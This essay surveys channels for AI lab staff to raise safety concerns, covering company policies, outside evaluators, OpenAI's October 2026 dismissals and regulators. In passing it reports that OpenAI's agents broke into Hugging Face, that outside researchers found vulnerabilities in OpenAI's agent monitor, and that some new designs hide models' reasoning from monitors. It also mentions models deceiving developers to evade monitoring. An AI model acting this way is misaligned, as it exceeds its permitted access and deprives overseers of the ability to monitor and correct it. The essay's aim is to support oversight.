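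This committee is the obvious place to take a warning for someone whose managers have refused to delay a dangerous launch, but AIWI finds no direct route to it in the policy. She would have to persuade Compliance to escalate her report, or write to a director on her own initiative. The committee's stated power is over releases, so a dangerous model that OpenAI keeps for its own use could fall outside it. That is a serious gap if companies start to hold back their most capable systems.

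AIWI considers eight of its 13 recommendations on the old policy significantly or partly addressed. One improvement is that Compliance now coordinates the reports. They used to go through the legal team, which Transformer criticised because the same lawyers would have to respond on the company's behalf. AIWI still cannot tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. It also finds no way to appeal, and no binding language that would let an employee enforce the promise of no retaliation beyond what the law already guarantees.

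OpenAI does not require anyone to use these channels first. Its policy allows staff to go to a government authority without telling the company, and forbids retaliation against those who do so in good faith. The case for warning OpenAI first therefore depends on whether the channels are useful.

### Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Their reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer's conduct go to Anthropic's president. AIWI thinks the policy may also cover research partners and the organisations that test Anthropic's models.

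Kaplan and the president, Daniela Amodei, are co-founders of Anthropic, so a report to either reaches someone who understands the framework and has influence over a launch. But neither is independent of management, and both have a large personal stake in the company's success. The arrangement should work well when a breach is a mistake the leadership would want to correct, but badly when the leadership approved it.

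AIWI calls this a partial whistleblowing policy because it leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. Its narrow scope also limits its use for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. A researcher who thinks one week of biological testing is too short can report this under the policy only if Anthropic committed to longer or more thorough testing.

Safety frameworks often avoid such commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies qualified important actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who had the final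 decision or a veto. It is hard to report a breach of such vague promises. Some commitments had also weakened in later versions, which reduces what a channel for reporting breaches can cover.

Anthropic's other unusual body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described in 2023 as a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, and that number was due to grow to a majority of the board. The trust is more independent of management than any other recipient described here, though a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

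The trust has power over who sits on the board, but it cannot order a new test or cancel a launch. If the trustees were convinced that Anthropic had become reckless, they could replace directors, who could then replace executives, but that could take months. The trust would therefore be little help to a researcher a week before a launch. It might be the right audience for a warning that the company is repeatedly breaking its promises, or that its whole strategy is too dangerous. The reporting process in the RSP policy sends warnings to executives, so she would have to approach the trustees herself.

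| Recipient | Can staff reach it directly? | Is it independent of management? | Can it stop a launch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Compliance team | Yes, anonymously if they wish | Unclear | No stated power; it can escalate |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Not through the concerns policy | No | No; it advises leadership |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Not through the concerns policy | Yes, by its 2024 membership | It can delay a release |
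| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, anonymously if they wish | No | No such power in AIWI's account of the channel |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not through the RSP channel | Yes | No; it can replace some directors |

At both companies, the recipients staff can easily reach have no stated power to stop a launch, and the more independent ones are harder to reach. An ordinary manager who controls the schedule and is willing to listen may be a better recipient than any of them.

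### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other companies have published much less. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, according to *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Its staff can use the channels in Google's Code of Conduct, which covers the extended workforce as well as employees and has a "no retaliation" clause. xAI says it keeps its policy private because the policy applies only to xAI employees, according to the institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). That is a weak reason, since people deciding whether to work there might want to read it.

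METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Microsoft as one of twelve companies with a frontier safety framework. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 25% on whether it has an executive in charge of risk, because it mentions a similar role but doesn't describe it in detail. Anthropic scored 75%, and the median was zero.

AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels* compares the channels that seven frontier developers disclose for whistleblowing and ethical concerns. It finds that companies vary widely in which concerns they accept, how they protect people from retaliation, and how independent their reviewers are. So a colleague's good experience at one company is weak evidence about what would happen to a researcher at another.

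A separate assessment shows where the differences lie. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies out of ten on a long list of criteria. These are the results for the five Western ones:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
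| Investigation of reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three Chinese companies in the assessment, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, averaged 0.5 or less. The scores date from November 2025, so they do not reflect OpenAI's new policy or Anthropic's decision to publish. Google came first overall despite having no dedicated public policy for DeepMind, partly because it described its procedures in answers to the institute's survey, which outsiders can do little to verify.

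The companies did much better at receiving reports than at dealing with them. Four of the five scored at least 7 for their reporting channels, but none scored above 3 for investigations. None of the eight offered a formal right of appeal or promised to monitor for retaliation for a year after a case closed. Meta scored full marks for having a channel run by an outside provider, but zero for specifically protecting reports about AI safety. A Meta employee could easily report bribery, but might not know whether the company would protect them for warning about a dangerous model.

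Google scored full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, compared with 7 for Anthropic and 5 for OpenAI. Such a channel could matter a great deal when the executive responsible for a launch also cut the tests. None of these scores shows that the person who receives a complaint can stop a launch. At Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, a researcher who wants a delay would probably still have to persuade the managers in charge.

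California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel through which certain employees can report catastrophic risks, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. METR (2026) summarises the main thresholds as more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue. AIWI notes that the law also requires monthly updates to the person who reported the risk and quarterly reports to officers and directors, and that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly promise either. The quarterly reports could be especially valuable because the board would hear about warnings even if managers didn't pass them on.

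### Publishing the policy, and publishing the results

Outsiders can learn from these documents what a company has promised, which may be quite different from what happens when someone makes a report. AIWI's campaign asks companies for two levels of transparency to close this gap. At Level 1, a company publishes its whistleblowing policy in enough detail for others to judge it, including whom it protects, which concerns it covers, who investigates, how long investigations take, how investigators stay independent, and whether staff can enforce their rights. Announcing that a policy exists, with a hotline number and a general promise not to retaliate, counts as Level 0.

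At Level 2, a company also publishes evidence of how its reporting system performs. This could include how many reports it received and resolved, what it changed as a result, how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of those who made reports later left the company. Regular surveys could show whether staff know about the channel and trust it.

When Anthropic published its RSP policy, AIWI found that four of six major AI companies still had not published theirs, and no company had reached Level 2. Anthropic has come closest. It promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and it has informally told METR how much staff use its channel. Many companies elsewhere publish statistics about whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so.

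AIWI argues that publishing a policy does a company no harm, because the policy contains no trade secrets. This seems right for Level 1. Level 2 is a little harder, since a company that receives only a handful of safety reports a year could reveal who was involved by describing each case. It could avoid this by publishing only totals. Readers would need to interpret these carefully, because a company with no reports might have no problems or might have frightened its staff into silence.

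There are signs of the second possibility. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies and found that many did not know about their company's internal whistleblowing system or did not understand it. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider claimed that managers automatically learned when somebody took the training on internal whistleblowing. These accounts are anonymous and come from people who chose to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Companies could easily find out by running their own anonymous surveys.

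Some companies have resisted even the first step. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one AI company had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Neither Meta nor Alphabet answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may add some pressure. Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the code's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, such as on the company's website.

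### Internal audit as a contact point

Publishing a policy does not give staff an independent person to talk to. Schuett's proposal for an internal audit function would address this more directly. An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works. It sits outside the management hierarchy and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Banks and other large companies have long had such teams.

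Schuett uses the Three Lines Model, a standard way to divide responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell the product form the first line and manage its risks day to day. Specialists in areas such as compliance and security form the second line, and they support and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line and tells the board whether it can believe what the other two report. The board needs this check because outside directors work part-time and rely on executives for information. For example, a chief risk officer might report that a model passed its biological tests, and an internal auditor could add that the tests lasted one week instead of the six the company had promised in its framework.

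Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also receive warnings from staff. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not answer to the research lead. They could take the case to the board and advise the engineer on other steps. Because they work inside the company, the engineer could show them sensitive results that would be dangerous to publish. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal auditors.

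This would combine advantages that the existing channels mostly offer separately. Staff could reach the auditors directly, as they can OpenAI's Compliance team, and the auditors would report to people with authority over management. The auditors could not stop a launch, but they could make sure the board knew about the problem before the launch happened. They could also sit in on meetings and interview staff to check the company's evidence without waiting for a complaint.

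Auditing may not work so well in practice. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. The auditors may annoy researchers and slow decisions, although a dangerous launch might need to be delayed. The hardest problem may be finding qualified people, because few auditors understand frontier AI and few AI researchers know how to audit. An auditor who cannot judge a biological test could confirm that it took place but miss that it was badly designed.

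Internal audit would help most with breaches. Assessing a specific danger would also require technical specialists. General forecasts of catastrophe are outside auditors' normal work, though they could still check whether the company ever showed its own researchers' forecasts to the board.

Few companies have committed to anything like this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve safety frameworks zero for involving internal audit. A company, particularly one as large as Google or Microsoft, may have internal auditors its framework doesn't mention, but a researcher at one of those seven companies would not learn from the framework that she could go to them.

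## The case for consulting an independent safety organisation

Before a researcher accuses anyone, she may want a second opinion from someone outside her company. Specialists at an independent safety organisation such as METR can keep her concerns confidential, and they don't answer to the executives who set launch dates. If she thinks one week of biological testing is too short, they could tell her whether she is right and what evidence would prove it.

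That advice would help her judge whether she could persuade an impartial observer, which is one of De George's conditions and is hard for her to assess alone. If an outside specialist thinks the tests were adequate, she can find that out in private. She can go back to her managers with a better argument if the specialist shares her concern.

AI companies accept much of this reasoning. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help "validate safety claims" and "protect against blind spots". In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal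 models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). People with inside knowledge of four competitors may be able to tell whether one company's practice is unusual, which its own managers may not know.

The right organisation depends on the subject. METR focuses on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. A question about biological tests might be better for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

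These organisations aren't tied to a company's launch schedule, but they are less independent than they may look because they rely on companies for access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

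Their expertise also has limits. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, spending a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them admitting that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

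### Why companies object to informal contact

Companies worry mainly about trade secrets. A model's design, or architecture, may be worth a great deal to a rival, who might learn a lot from a short description. Evaluators that work with several competitors hold secrets belonging to all of them, which makes them attractive targets for hackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

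A company can also fairly say that individual employees cannot judge alone what is safe to share. A researcher usually knows one part of a project well, so she may remove everything that looks secret to her and still leave in a detail that would reveal a lot to someone who knows the rest. If hundreds of employees made such decisions in private conversations, the company would struggle to notice or trace a leak.

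But an outsider may need to know the secret to judge the danger. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. For example, a new architecture might make a model more capable while hiding more of its reasoning, which would make it both a valuable trade secret and a safety problem. A rule against discussing architectures would then prevent staff from consulting anyone outside about it.

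The company's objection is a good argument for creating an authorised way to talk to outsiders, but a much weaker argument for forbidding the conversation. Some questions need no authorisation. For example, the researcher can ask SecureBio how long a competent biological test usually takes without naming her employer's model or showing anyone the schedule. If the specialist needs to see the schedule, the researcher needs either the company's permission or a justification for acting without it.

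### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation into a suspected leak. The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October 2026. Much of the dispute concerns the researchers' contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the fullest account. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, with Wang among the co-authors, on "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem. People can read this reasoning for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer while writing less down.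 Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs.

Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

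Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for a different reason. OpenAI had agreed to a limited METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

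OpenAI first told the *Wall Street Journal* that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces the statement). It later told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not published what information they mishandled.

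Each of the three described a different explanation from the company:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reprinted.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.
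- Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her the inbox for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, which makes it harder to understand what she did wrong. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

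The three also wrote to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, and published the letter on 8 October. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, make sure people can still monitor its most advanced models, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the safety field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, by their account, they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives.

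OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. It agreed that companies across the industry should commit to keeping models open to monitoring, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

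| Matter | Agreed | Disputed | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal messages | Korbak used Signal with Greenblatt; some of the three had set messages to disappear | Whether anyone shared confidential information | What the deleted messages said |
| Contact with METR | OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR | Whether he followed company procedures | Which conversations OpenAI objected to |
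| The executive's inbox | Wang had access, and OpenAI does not object to the access itself | Whether her conduct justified dismissal | What else OpenAI holds against her |
| The Information's story | OpenAI treated it as a leak | Whether Greenblatt or the three had any part in it | Who the source was |
| The reason for the dismissals | All three had raised safety concerns | Whether those concerns were the real reason | What the further "breach of trust" was |

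This evidence doesn't settle who is right. Korbak's assignment is a good defence against the charge of talking to METR, but it would not have allowed him to discuss every subject or use whatever app he liked. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which may be true, but using them also erased a record that could have cleared him.

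OpenAI has made an accusation that nobody outside the company can check. Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI, accepts that it might have legal, ethical or practical reasons to withhold the details. But the company could still have given the three a written explanation, which they say they never received.

The dismissals can frighten other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because staff don't know which conversations to avoid. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, but publishing clear rules would be sensible whether or not it is accurate.

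### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas led the letter, which contained 11 sets of questions. The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered this a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

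The letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers". That is a little ahead of the evidence, since the researchers say they revealed nothing confidential.

The deadline was 13 November, and it is unclear whether OpenAI answered by then. It has replied late before. An August letter from Rep. Greg Casar and other members of Congress set a deadline of 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*), and OpenAI's reply was dated 31 August. Casar called the reply "insufficient" (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats gain control of both chambers, and the power to subpoena, on 3 January, so the same questions may be harder to avoid in 2027.

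### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher in a similar dispute two and a half years earlier. In April 2024, The Information reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that an internal investigation preceded those firings too.

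Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI was really punishing him for taking security concerns to its board. He also said his outside conversations were normal at the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this.

In both cases, OpenAI objected to how staff had handled information, and the people it dismissed replied that they had followed the company's normal practice. Such a reply could be sincere and still not protect an employee, because a written policy may forbid what colleagues have tolerated for years. A researcher who wants to consult an outsider should therefore ask for written permission and keep a copy of exactly what she shares. If the company later objected to the conversation, the written permission would show that it had agreed.

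Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly that it fired him for sharing a document, so people could judge whether that deserved dismissal. But even the people OpenAI fired in 2026 say they don't know exactly what it thinks they did.

### Evaluators inside the company

A contract between the company and an evaluator could remove much of this uncertainty. The company would name the outsiders staff may talk to, check their security and agree what they may see. An employee who told them about a problem would then be using an authorised channel. The evaluators could also look for the evidence themselves, so she would not have to take any documents out of the company.

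On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

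This would make it much easier for an Anthropic employee to ask for a second opinion. But model architectures, customer data and legally privileged information are off limits. An employee worried about an architecture that hides a model's reasoning could show METR how the model behaves, but could not explain the design behind that behaviour.

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, so the contracts it had mentioned in its reply to the dismissed researchers now exist. Their terms fall well short of his promise, as Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains:

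| Evaluator | Main task at OpenAI | Important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | A second, broader assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
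| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publication of results about models kept in-house |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so a researcher who found that the company had cut a promised test from six weeks to one would be bringing them a concern outside their assignments.

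She might also be unable to approach them privately. OpenAI has approved a list of employees who can talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack chats, where they might otherwise notice a concern without being approached. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

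Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is defensible because it stops Apollo from publishing office rumours as findings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An employee on the approved list could also point Apollo to a log it already has permission to read, so that Apollo could verify the problem without relying on her word.

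The rule about approaching Apollo is harder to defend. Someone who fears retaliation needs to know that her first conversation will remain private. Wang expects staff to be too afraid to tell the auditors what is happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In October, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI could protect its secrets without learning which employee had spoken if it required the interviewer to sign a confidentiality agreement and keep sensitive details on company systems.

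Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to placing permanent inspectors in large banks. Those inspectors work for regulators, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and negotiate what they may see. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on Congress to require AI developers to embed outside evaluators. Such a law would help worried employees most if it also gave evaluators the right to interview them in private.

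## The case for reporting to a regulator or government safety institute

A regulator gets its access from the law, while an embedded evaluator gets it from a contract with the company. If the researcher tells an official that her company cut biological testing from six weeks to one, the official may be able to order the company to hand over both schedules and the results, without her having to copy anything. This makes it much easier to satisfy De George's requirement of documents that would persuade an impartial observer, because the regulator can demand them.

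The official can also hide the source of the question by asking several companies the same thing at once. In August 2026, the European Commission sent one set of questions to more than 30 AI companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those questions were about training data, and nothing suggests that a tip prompted them, but the same method could protect an employee, because a company that receives the same letter as 30 others has little reason to suspect its own staff.

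A regulator can also penalise a company that ignores it. It can do most of this without publicity, so a mistaken warning doesn't expose the researcher's colleagues to public blame, and only a few officials learn any dangerous details.

All of this depends on finding an official body that will accept her report, has power over the problem, and can act before the launch. Existing bodies differ greatly on all three points.

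### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, against companies that make general-purpose models. It opened an anonymous reporting tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls this the world's first reporting channel specifically for people who work in AI.

Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use the EU AI Office's reporting channel. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They also receive a secure inbox through which the Office can ask further questions without learning who they are. This matters because officials can do little with an anonymous report if they cannot ask the person who sent it what it means.

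The Office confirms that it has received a report within seven working days, says within 14 working days whether the matter falls within its powers, and reports on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Three staff members receive all the reports, and AIWI says they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else. AIWI advised the Office on the channel's policies, so it is not neutral, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice.

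A researcher in California can use the tool, but EU law would protect her from retaliation only if it governs her contract. She doesn't need proof, because the Office accepts reports of possible violations and of other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. She needs to choose the right form, because the Commission runs a separate complaints tool for the general public. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the complaints tool requires a name and contact details and doesn't cover the duties that apply to general-purpose models.

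Until August 2026, the Office could receive a report about such a model but could not enforce the rules. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to require developers to produce documents and, if these are insufficient, to evaluate the model itself. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the EU market.

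The Commission began using these powers in late August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of the models with the greatest risks had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. By November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

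The Commission can demand any relevant document, but it has to know what to ask for, and a company can answer a vague question truthfully without revealing much. An employee who helped build one of these models could tell the Office which design document to request and whether the company's answer left out anything important.

The Office is a suitable place to report a specific danger as well as a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so running only one week of biological tests might be unlawful even if the company never promised six. Help Net Security quotes a technology executive who expects the Office to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year. An order to finish the tests would be more useful to the researcher than a fine.

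The main weakness is speed. If the company plans to launch its model next week, it may do so before the Office has decided whether the report falls within its powers. In late November, the Commission was still collecting basic facts about incidents from the summer. The Office is also short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 in July. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them.

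The Office's authority is also less certain over models that never reach the European market. It could probably do little about a launch limited to the United States, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

### California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services

Under California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own published safety framework. In California, this closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described. If a developer's framework promises six weeks of testing and the developer cuts it to one, it breaks state law, and the Attorney General is the obvious official to tell.

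The law also protects certain safety staff who report to the Attorney General, and AIWI expected the office to introduce a whistleblower channel. The penalty is a weak threat, though, because a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. A lawsuit might deter the company more than the fine, since a public claim that it broke its own safety promises could worry customers and investors. But a lawsuit would also end the confidentiality that was one of the reasons for reporting to an official.

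SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Such incidents include a death or injury that results from the theft of a model or from loss of control over it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

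A shortened test schedule is not an incident of this kind. The researcher would have a much stronger case for going to the Office of Emergency Services if she had watched a model disable its own monitoring. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so an employee's report could also reveal that the company missed the deadline.

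Developers must also send this office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used in-house, so it may learn about systems that no customer has seen. The office cannot impose penalties itself, and because it specialises in disaster response, it may need outside help to judge the quality of a summary about deceptive models.

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. Neither is a regulator. They have tested companies' models through voluntary agreements, but have no power of their own to demand a document, delay a launch or fine anyone.

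Neither institute appears to run a channel for reports from company staff. A researcher could still write to someone there, but she would have no published procedure to follow like the AI Office's, which has a secure inbox and deadlines for a reply. She also couldn't be sure who would read her message, or whether the institute would raise it with her employer.

The best reason to contact an institute is its expertise. Its scientists may already have tested the model the researcher is worried about, and they can work with government specialists in biological weapons, whom a private evaluator may not be able to consult. If the company agreed, they might run the missing tests themselves, which could settle the question faster than arguing about what the law requires.

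But the company has to agree, and an institute that confronts a developer with an employee's confidential warning may, like METR, find it harder to get access to the next model. The institute can tell ministers or other officials what it has learned, and they may have powers that it lacks. It is therefore more like a well-informed adviser than a regulator. A researcher can reasonably ask it whether a danger is real, but she should not rely on it to stop a launch.

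### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC, by contrast, has strong powers and long experience with confidential tips, but its authority covers securities law, not AI safety. It cannot penalise a company merely for testing its models too briefly, though it might act if the company falsely told investors that it tested every model for six weeks. Securities law also covers private companies that sell shares, so this can apply to a developer that is not listed on a stock exchange. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts under a different securities rule, which forbids companies to obstruct tips.

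The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes how the agency protects whistleblowers. With some exceptions, the law forbids SEC staff to disclose information that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity. When the SEC publishes an award decision, it typically removes the case name and the percentage of the penalty that the whistleblower received, since a colleague could combine such details to identify them.

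The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. Regulators can be useful even when the employer is not hostile. In fiscal year 2024, one person received more than $37 million after persistent internal reports led the employer to investigate and report its own misconduct, which prompted an SEC investigation.

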